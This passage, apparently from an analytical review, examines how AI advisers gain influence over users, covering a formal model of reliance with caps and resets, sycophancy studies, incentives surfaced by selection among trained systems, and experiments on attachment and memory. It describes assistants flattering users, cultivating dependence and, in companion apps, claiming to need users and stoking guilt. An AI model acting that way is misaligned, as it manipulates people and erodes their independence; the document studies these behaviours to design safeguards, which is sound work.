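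Checking each message works no better if the check measures how far the message can move the person's behaviour. Oberman considers a rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes, because a message affects only the share of behaviour that follows advice, and the permitted shift grows with that share. A fixed limit would also miss cultivation, since a message can flatter someone while recommending what they already intended to do.

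These results cover checks on how much a message changes behaviour. They don't rule out a filter that recognises and removes flattery or dependence-building, which would lower η directly. But such a filter has to be accurate, and filters used in training on simulated users sometimes produced subtler manipulation. A fixed limit might also catch an attempt to use reliance after it had built up, but only if someone knew how much reliance there was.

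Oberman's definition of loss is disputable because it measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, so even a benevolent adviser reduces that power. If the adviser in the example always recommended the hard task, the person would earn the full 1 per round, but the guarantee would still be only 1 − ε. A separate term in the accounts credits the adviser for the help. Oberman defends the guarantee with the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. This argument is strongest where people can't easily stop deferring. A patient who follows nine-tenths of a doctor's advice, but would notice and leave if the advice turned bad, has given up less power than this measure implies. In the model, ε doesn't fall when the advice gets worse.

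### Caps and resets

An influence cap keeps ε at or below a ceiling in every round, whatever the adviser does. This limits how much the person can lose through deferring to the adviser:

loss ≤ ceiling ÷ (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) appears because the adviser gets a new chance to redirect the person every round, and the other because one bad choice can spoil all later rounds. With γ = 0.9 and a gain of at most 1 per round, the total gain is at most 10, and a 5% ceiling allows a loss of up to 5. With γ = 0.95, the same ceiling allows a loss of up to 20, which is the entire possible gain. A ceiling that sounds strict may therefore guarantee little over a long relationship. The guarantee is much stronger where one bad choice doesn't affect later ones, as in the hard-task example, where a 5% ceiling limits the loss to 5% a round.

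A cap on reliance leaves the incentive to cultivate it in place unless the cap is very low. With a cap of 10%, the adviser in the worked example would still spend about the first ten rounds cultivating reliance, until it reached the cap. Frequent enough resets remove the incentive but do not cap reliance within a session. If an adviser cultivated reliance anyway, fifteen rounds would raise it from zero to 13%, or from 50% to 57% if the reset lowered it only to 50%.

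Someone also has to enforce a cap from outside the conversation. An employer could let staff consult an assistant on only a fifth of their cases, so that it can direct at most a fifth of their decisions. Nobody has that kind of control over a person using an assistant at home. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise that tests whether people can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. An organisation could use it to set a more selective cap, restricting access for staff who miss too many mistakes. This requires measuring reliance, which shares some of the difficulties of measuring a reserve. A simple limit on the number of consultations avoids those difficulties but treats careful and careless users alike.

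Neither safeguard undoes what the adviser has already caused. Oberman gives the example of a person in a good situation, worth 1 per round, who can be steered permanently into a bad one, worth 0. If an adviser under a 5% ceiling recommends the step into the bad one every round, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that the person is still in the good situation after 50 rounds is only about 8%.

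Resets fail in the same way if the adviser's aim is the fatal step. Suppose each of its messages both recommends the step and cultivates reliance at η = 0.01. Reliance starts at zero and never passes 13%, yet the chance that the person takes the step within a single 15-round session is about 65%. A reset removes an approval-seeking adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance, but it doesn't guarantee this for an adviser with another objective. The cap's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, but it holds for every policy the adviser could follow.

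### Three things called a reset

Oberman defines a reset as returning ε to a low starting value and describes this as a "memory wipe". The two are different, because ε describes the person and not the machine. The word "reset" can refer to any of three changes:

- restoring the person's independence, so that they follow the advice no more than they did at the start;
- erasing the machine's record of earlier conversations;
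- ending the period over which the system earns reward, so that nothing a user does later counts towards its objective.

The proof requires only that a cultivating message earns nothing after the session ends, and either of two changes is enough to ensure this. Restoring the person's independence removes the added reliance that would have earned later approval. Ending the reward period means that later approval no longer counts toward the objective, even if the person stays just as reliant.

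Erasing the machine's record is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. If the person remains reliant and later approval still counts, a cultivating message in the worked example earns the same return of 0.19 as it would without a reset. An adviser without memory cannot tell how reliant a user has become, so it cannot stop cultivating when reliance reaches 47%, but it can still gain by cultivating in every message. With the same numbers, this earns about 1.2 more in total discounted approval than always answering plainly. Erasing the record might help indirectly if messages that draw on personal details cultivate reliance more effectively, because losing those details would lower η.

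A partial return to independence between sessions may not be enough to make cultivation unprofitable. If people keep a fixed share of their added reliance after each session, cultivation becomes profitable in 15-round sessions once that share exceeds about 5%, because sessions of that length are already close to the threshold. In 10-round sessions, the share would have to exceed about 45%. How long a session can safely be therefore depends on how much added reliance users keep after the assistant's memory is cleared, which only experiments can establish.

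Ending the reward period removes the adviser's reason to increase users' reliance but does not reduce their existing reliance. The system or its owner could still use that reliance for some other purpose, so ending the reward period does less for users than restoring their independence.

### When the reward period really ends

Developers may think they already end the reward period after every reply. In ordinary reinforcement learning for a chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for well-being, likewise finds that preference training mainly rewards replies that feel supportive in the moment. If the reward period does end after every reply, γ is zero, and in Oberman's model an adviser that gives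 future rewards no weight never invests in being relied on.

Training can lead a model to optimise for consequences over a longer period than its developers have in mind. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes this period from the unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one interaction with a user. OpenAI's account of how it tests updates shows one way the two can differ. Before releasing an update, the company tries it on a small group of users and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which can reflect whether people come back. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, partly because the results of such a test were positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it within days.

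An earlier paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), shows that selection among finished systems can bring back an incentive that training had hidden. In its experiment, agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating reduced an agent's reward in the current round but increased it in the next. The agents earned credit only for the current round, so they should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they didn't. But when an outer loop periodically replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth, agents often learned to cooperate, because the loop compared results over many rounds.

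Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this effect by rotating the agents among parallel copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own investment. This worked in the simple tests but not well in a simulated news recommender, where systems selected by the outer loop shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further. Product testing selects much more weakly than their outer loop, because it makes one decision per update while their loop made many. But a developer who relies on short reward periods should also know whether release decisions favour versions that bring people back.

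### Does cultivation cost approval?

The case for resets depends on c being positive. If a cultivating message earns as much approval as a plain answer, the patience threshold falls to zero. If it earns more, even an adviser that cares only about the current round will cultivate, and resets won't remove the incentive, however frequent they are.

Experiments with flattery suggest that this may be common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, in both imagined situations and live conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. At the end of the three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely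 to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. When participants could choose among response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

These results suggest that flattery can raise approval immediately and make people more inclined to return for advice. Neither study measured ε, since wanting advice is different from following it. An adviser doesn't need to be patient to flatter people this way. The simpler explanation for sycophancy is that training rewarded replies that people liked when they read them, though Oberman calls it "the empirical face of the cultivation incentive".

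Real ratings from Claude users are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They gave well below-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently acted against their own values, and often expressed regret in them. Approval may therefore fall when people discover that following the advice hurt them, contrary to the assumption that reliance always increases it.

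The choice of reward also matters. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The developer had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of disempowering replies much. For such replies, c may be close to zero under a carefully built reward and negative under raw user ratings. A developer could try to make c positive by penalising flattery in the reward, and there would then be an incentive for short sessions to remove.

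Changing the length of the reward period can even backfire. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system gained by planning ahead. They also describe clickbait, which raises a user's engagement immediately but erodes trust in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always serves it, while one that looks further ahead does not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the reward period discourages influence that lowers approval at first and raises it later, as in Oberman's model, but encourages influence that has the opposite effect.

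### How people's reliance actually changes

In Oberman's equation, only cultivation raises reliance, so plain answers never do, however good they are. Oberman omits quality deliberately, to obtain guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is. The omission matters more for the incentive result, because if plain answers also build reliance, cultivating gains the adviser only the difference between the two rates. An adviser might then have no reason to cultivate but still become highly influential by being right, and a short reset that changed only its incentives would not prevent that.

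Studies of repeated use find that people do respond to an AI's quality. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews work on legal decisions in which trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. It also cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections.

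Repeated use can also make people less receptive to advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves expert accepted less of the advice as the rounds went on, apparently because they tired of reconciling it with their own judgement. Sometimes withholding advice slowed this decline, but it tended to reduce acceptance among people who rated their own expertise as low.

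This complicates a cap that works by making the assistant advise less often. Confident users might give each recommendation more weight when there are fewer of them, which would offset some of the reduction. The cap's overall effect on reliance would depend on both the number of recommendations and the share that people accept, and a single ε doesn't separate them.

How much someone relies on an AI can also depend on other people. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn both from their own experience and from watching one another. These users can reach what the paper calls verification collapse, in which people stop checking the AI's output. Someone who regained their independence through a reset might then lose it again by copying colleagues. Oberman's guarantees apply to one relationship at a time. He also notes that the people who set and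 enforce caps use AI advice themselves, so the adviser may influence the caps.

### What the model leaves out

The model represents reliance as a single number, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of advice. Someone may always follow an assistant's navigation directions but never consult it about their marriage, so a low average could hide complete deference in one area of life. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, chosen because it is simple enough to support proofs. Oberman expects the results to hold for other rules in which reliance can grow only up to a limit and fades over time.

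The model also assumes that the person can only obey the message or ignore it. A driver told to turn left might instead infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice in this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so his upper limits on the loss still hold but may overstate it. It is still unknown whether such a person's power falls steadily as reliance grows.

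The model holds people's goals fixed, so an adviser can direct someone's actions but cannot change what they want. Oberman leaves influence over goals to future work. Neither the cap nor the reset has any proven effect on that influence, and ε, like Heitzig and Potham's metric, could miss it entirely.

Finally, the model assumes that people's unaided abilities stay the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested this with arithmetic and reading comprehension. After sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, people who lost access to an AI performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never used one. Oberman acknowledges that such a loss can occur without any incentive on the adviser's part and that neither a cap nor a reset would limit it. A reset could bring someone's reliance back to zero and still leave them worse at the task than before they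 used the assistant.

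## Discouraging exclusive attachment

In Oberman's model, an adviser gains influence when people follow its advice. An assistant can also gain influence through affection, because someone who is fond of it may act for its sake even when it has given no advice, as some GPT-4o users did when they campaigned against its withdrawal. Developers can slow the growth of this kind of influence by training an assistant not to encourage bonds that crowd out other people, but they first have to decide which bonds do that.

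### What makes an attachment exclusive

Exclusive attachment has two elements, a bond and displacement. A bond exists when the person would miss this particular assistant and would not accept an equally good replacement. Displacement occurs when the assistant leads them to turn less often to other people or sources available to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a similar criterion, attachment "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations".

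A person can like an assistant, or use it often, without it taking the place of anyone or anything else. Justified trust also differs from attachment, because it depends on the assistant's record. Someone who trusts an adviser for good reasons will follow less of its advice if the advice gets worse, while attachment can survive a lot of bad advice.

A housebound person with no one else to talk to might spend hours a day with an assistant and dread losing it. The assistant is their only confidant, but the bond isn't exclusive under this definition because it displaces nobody. It would become exclusive if they began refusing visits or phone calls to keep talking to the assistant. This seems right as a judgement about the person's welfare, but it doesn't account for the assistant's influence over them. Nobody else is there to offer a second opinion, and isolation may strengthen the bond. *The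 User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research by Xie and Pentina in which distressed and isolated people could become attached to the companion chatbot Replika when it gave them emotional support. An assistant that kept urging this person to see friends would only remind them that they had none, and a rule against exclusive attachment would do little about their share of the influence reserve.

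A programmer may use one assistant all day without feeling attached to it. If they would switch to a better model tomorrow, they have no bond with the current one, even if they would struggle without any assistant. They may have stopped asking colleagues for help, which is a real loss, but making the assistant less warm would not restore that habit. Questionnaires can blur the difference between dependence and attachment. One item discussed in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, asks whether people feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". A programmer with a deadline could truthfully agree without being attached to the assistant. But the study found emotional effects among participants who mostly did not use chatbots for companionship, so using an assistant for work does not rule out a bond.

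A user who says the assistant is their best friend may be joking, complimenting it or describing their life accurately. The remark suggests that they like the assistant and perhaps feel a bond with it, but it doesn't show that the assistant has replaced other people. If the user still sees their other friends every week, the attachment isn't exclusive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, treats romantic feelings similarly. In its sample reply, the assistant tells the user that such feelings are acceptable if they don't affect real-life relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters.

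These judgements depend on facts about a person's life that may never come up in conversation. Developers can more easily restrict the assistant's own messages, because they can do so without deciding whether any particular user is too attached. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes messages that developers could prohibit. Companions claimed to need their users, called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love conditional on the user's investment. When one participant's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her.

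### Turning warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* tested the effects of changing how strongly an AI seeks a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-70B and a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it processes text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Adding the vector produced replies with more simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signals of investment in the user, while subtracting it made replies cooler and more formal. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, with 0 as the model's normal behaviour.

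Of the 2,028 UK adults recruited, 1,996 completed at least one session. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a vector strength, a topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

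The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All differences are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
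| Stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) |

Most of these differences are modest, and all come from questionnaires. The reliance score combines wishing to consult the AI between sessions with having used its information or advice that week, so it is related to ε but does not measure it. What people discussed affected this score about three times as much as the model's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Making the assistant more reserved would therefore leave much of this reliance in place if people kept bringing it personal problems.

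Attachment peaked at a vector strength of +0.5, as did engagement and the wish for future companionship. It was lower at +1, perhaps because so much displayed emotion put people off. A developer who toned down a very effusive companion could therefore make its users more attached. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of +0.28, which is below the peak, so reducing this behaviour in a typical model should weaken attachment.

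In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People had tired of the warmer versions and come to like the cooler ones more. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. This rise came from the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Participants earned £12 an hour, so some may have been sorry to lose the income, but pay cannot explain the difference between versions.

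Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can crave a thing that they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it, which stood for wanting, had risen or fallen. They found that 23% came to like it less but want it more. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern. There was one additional person for every 11 when personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version were compared with policy debates with a relationship-avoiding one. The researchers treat the pattern as a sign that dependency is forming. That is a strong interpretation, because their main classification uses only the direction of each trend and so doesn't distinguish someone whose sadness rose slightly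 from someone who became distraught.

Relationship-seeking improved people's mood slightly just after a conversation, but after a month it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy group improved and the personal group stayed the same, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences could explain this.

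### What memory added

Memory made little difference to most outcomes. In the memory condition, another model wrote daily and weekly summaries of the user's conversations, including their preferences and emotions, facts about their life and any advice the AI had given. The chatbot received these summaries at the start of later sessions, with instructions to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants in the memory group averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other group.

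Even so, memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or on their emotional or social health. It did shift their view of the AI 3.0 points from tool towards friend, and increased their impression that AI assistants are conscious by 4.5 points. On measures of the relationship itself, Kirk and colleagues report some improvements but mostly null results.

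Warmth may make people feel remembered even when they are not. Among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the others. The experiment's month of short conversations also gave the AI much less to remember than years of ordinary use would, so a longer memory could have effects that the experiment could not detect.

### A companion chatbot against word games

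Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found little sign that a companion chatbot is unusually habit-forming. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had continued using the chatbot and six were still using it. In the word game group, 40 (62%) had continued playing and 26 were still playing.

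The companion also had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to it reported larger effects on their social lives, which they mostly thought were good. People with poor mental health, low self-esteem or other signs of vulnerability did not report larger effects than other participants.

Word games are a demanding comparison because many people play them every day, and people can form a daily habit without becoming attached. The result does suggest caution about the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which participants stated a wish for future companionship, since people may say they are likely to seek out an AI companion and then not do it. But the Replika group was too small to rule out a strong effect on a few people. If 2% of users became seriously attached, a group of 78 would probably contain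 only one or two of them.

In a larger trial, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. According to Guingrich and Graziano, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so it may not have caused these changes. Participants who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, though these associations were all small.

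Summaries of the trial differ on whether the assigned conditions mattered. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* reports no significant effects, while *The User-In-Context Framework* reports that the type of voice and conversation influenced emotional dependence, and that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. In a related study of real use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

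People who choose an AI companion may differ from people who are assigned one in a study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing because users interacted less with other people, and an attachment becomes exclusive when it displaces other relationships in this way. The analysis adjusts for the many people who dropped out, but it cannot establish cause, because people who are already withdrawing from others may turn to a chatbot. About a quarter of those who took the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether.

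In these studies, most people who try an AI companion seem to form a weak bond or none, while a minority may form a strong one. Developers who judge a limit by its effect on the average user could therefore miss most of what it does.

### Written rules and what tests of them measure

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule called "Respect real-world ties". The assistant must support the user's connection to the wider world, and it may not engage in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. It also may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative, for example by flirting. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on its models may override it.

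In one of the document's examples, a user feels like giving up on their friends. The approved reply sympathises, then suggests telling the friends how they feel or talking to someone else they trust. The prohibited reply agrees that people let you down and invites the user to focus on "what you already have here with me". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. If training follows this commitment, it removes one reward for making people return. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

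OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more permissive about reliance. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code without learning to write it. This suits the programmer who uses an assistant all day. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This lets the assistant support the housebound user even though that person has nobody else.

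A written rule changes an assistant's behaviour only as far as training makes it follow the rule. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (Jang, 2025), an essay by a member of OpenAI's staff, explains that a model's behaviour reflects both explicit design decisions and how these generalise, sometimes with unintended results. Users can also change a model's manner by asking. When Kirk and colleagues simulated requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends", models given their persona through written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely changed. A developer who adds a line about healthy boundaries to an assistant's instructions may therefore be relying on users not to ask it to behave differently.

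OpenAI has published test results for its limit on emotional reliance. It updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, in October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians. On over 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged that 97% of the new model's replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. In ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies had fallen by about 80%. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) sets out these comparisons between versions. OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release tests.

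These are large improvements in the replies, but they were measured against OpenAI's own standard, and clinicians applying it agreed only 71–77% of the time. They also do not show that anyone became less attached. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement could alter the figure considerably. A better test of the limit would track whether these users saw more of other people after the update.

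The approved replies are also still warm. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant tells a user who prefers AI to real people that it is glad they enjoy talking and wants to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". In the terms of the steering experiment, expressing gladness is mild relationship-seeking behaviour, and mild to moderate levels produced the most attachment. The message about other people might counteract this, but Kirk and colleagues varied all the relationship-seeking behaviours together, so their results cannot show what happens when an assistant stays warm and drops only the exclusive language.

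California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

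SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from encouraging an exclusive bond. Its disclosures tell users that they are talking to an AI, which many attached users already know. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study knew this throughout, and they still became sadder at the end of each week. The reminders may help more by interrupting long sessions than by informing users.

### Whether coldness drives people away

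One objection to these limits is that people who find an assistant cold will switch to a companion app. Those who most wanted a bond would be the most likely to switch, so the limits could move them from a fairly careful developer to a careless one. The companions described in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* show how much worse such apps could be.

The steering experiment gives this objection some support. The relationship-seeking versions had their largest advantage in the first session, which is when a new user decides whether to come back. Kirk and colleagues paid people to return, so participants had time to come to like the cooler versions. Many ordinary users would not stay that long. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of participants felt more negative towards it, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Extreme reserve may therefore hurt users at emotional moments.

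But people found the cooler versions just as helpful, so those who use an assistant mainly for practical tasks have little reason to leave. Among the participants, general-purpose assistants were also a far more common source of companionship or support than dedicated companion products (68% against 5%). Many of these people may have started confiding in a tool they already used for other things, and without that opportunity they might not look for a companion. The Replika trial also gives some reason to doubt that people who try a companion app will keep using it.

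None of these studies followed users who could choose to leave, so the size of the effect is unknown. A rough calculation shows how large it would have to be to cancel the limit's benefit. In the steering experiment, one fewer person in 23 (about 4.3 percentage points) wanted the AI more while liking it less when the model avoided relationships. If moving to a companion app raised a user's risk of this by ten points, the limit would still reduce the total number of people affected unless more than about 30% of users left. If only the most vulnerable users left and the app raised their risk by 40 points, the threshold would be about 10%.

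A developer can lower the risk that users leave by first removing the assistant's claims that it needs the user or that their bond is exclusive, while keeping its ordinary kindness. Rules that apply to every provider also help, because users then have fewer unrestricted products to switch to.

### Sadness at parting and willingness to act

People who can part from an assistant without distress might also be less willing to do things on its behalf. None of these studies measured that willingness directly. The nearest measure comes from the end of Kirk and colleagues' experiment, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group said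 goodbye.

People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). Relationship-seeking versions of the model increased sadness by six points, but they did not significantly increase the share of people who said goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have done so out of politeness or curiosity. Still, if goodbyes are any guide to larger favours, a limit that makes parting less painful could leave people about as willing to act as before.

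Persuasion research also suggests that measuring people's feelings is no substitute for measuring their behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions. In the paper's own donation experiment, however, the AI's advantage extended to how much people gave.

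A feeling of responsibility for the AI may matter more than sadness, because it gives a person a reason to help the AI, while someone can grieve without doing anything. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a questionnaire that covers fear of losing the connection, guilt at neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it. Companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* encouraged guilt and protectiveness when they expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion responded to her morning greeting by asking repeatedly whether she really loved it. Banning an assistant from claiming such needs might therefore reduce the influence reserve more than a general reduction in warmth would, and take less away from users.

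Researchers could test this by changing the steering experiment slightly, so that participants could give up part of a bonus to keep the AI running instead of being offered a goodbye. In the original experiment, about 800 people used the relationship-seeking versions and about 800 used the relationship-avoiding ones. If 20% of the relationship-avoiding group paid, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rate about six percentage points higher in the relationship-seeking group. Adding a version that was equally warm but never claimed to need the user would show whether the narrower ban was enough.

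## Bounding what an assistant remembers

Limits on memory change what an assistant knows about the people it talks to, while limits on attachment change how it talks to them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI a memory made little difference to most outcomes, but they were mainly interested in warmth. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind that focused on memory. New York has restricted how chatbots may use what children have confided to them in earlier conversations, and the European Commission has proposed a broader restriction.

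### How an assistant remembers

A language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same whoever is using it. It responds only to the text in its context window, which holds the current conversation and any instructions from the developer. When an assistant seems to remember someone, software outside the model has saved text about that person and copied it into the new context window.

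Some products save short notes, such as "vegetarian" or "learning Portuguese", while others have a model summarise past conversations. A product can also keep whole conversations, search them for passages related to the user's latest message, and add the closest matches to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval. In the DeepMind trial, software rewrote a running summary at the end of each day and added it to the next day's instructions.

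Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she has a custody hearing on the 14th, and the software saves a note of it. On Thursday, she asks for help with a letter requesting leave from work. The software adds the note to the model's input along with her request, and the model suggests asking for the 14th off. Without the note, the model would leave the date blank.

Because this kind of memory is only text, a developer can delete it without changing the model. A company could instead train a separate version of the model on one user's data, but that would be harder to undo, because deleting stored text would not reverse the changes to the model's weights.

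### What a developer can restrict

A limit on session length restricts how much an assistant can learn in one conversation. A model can use anything still in its context window, so a conversation kept open for weeks acts as a memory even if the product saves no notes.

A limit on storage requires the software to delete information when a conversation ends or after a set time. A limit on use bars the assistant from drawing on past conversations, but the company keeps them and users can still reread them.

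Developers can also restrict which kinds of information an assistant remembers. It might keep a programmer's project files but discard what they said about their marriage. Personal information is not always easy to separate from the rest. A folder of tax documents shows who someone is married to and what they earn, and a draft novel may be mostly about the author's divorce.

### Three routes to influence

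Memory could increase an assistant's influence by letting it tailor what it writes. Advice that accounts for someone's job and family is more likely to suit them, so they have more reason to follow it. The same knowledge could help an assistant choose the argument or flattery most likely to work on them. In Oberman's model, this would raise η, which measures how strongly a message cultivates reliance.

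Memory could also make people feel known. Akbulut and colleagues draw on social penetration theory, the idea in psychology that people grow close by telling each other more, and more intimate, things. An assistant that starts afresh every day interrupts this process, at least on its own side. If the theory applies to chatbots, people should feel closer to one that remembers what they have told it.

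Finally, memory makes an assistant harder to leave. Someone who has spent a year explaining their illness, their family and their writing style would have to explain it all again to a competing assistant. They may stay even if they feel no affection for the assistant, and they would have a practical reason to object if the developer withdrew it. A developer could make switching easier without deleting anything by letting users take the assistant's notes about them to another company's assistant.

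### Five days with and without memory

Akbulut and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone first completed a survey, typically in 26 minutes, about their personality, hobbies, life events and circumstances. They then talked with an AI about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

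The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the AI. One kept nothing between sessions, another received the running summary of earlier conversations, and the third received a description of the participant that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the survey answers and that stayed the same every day. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five. The analysis covers 992 of them and their 4,960 conversations.

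The table gives the results as effect sizes, where 0.2 means a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. For outcomes measured daily, the standard deviation leaves out lasting differences between people, so these effects look larger than they would if those differences were included. Asterisks mark statistically significant results, and dashes mark outcomes with no daily trend.

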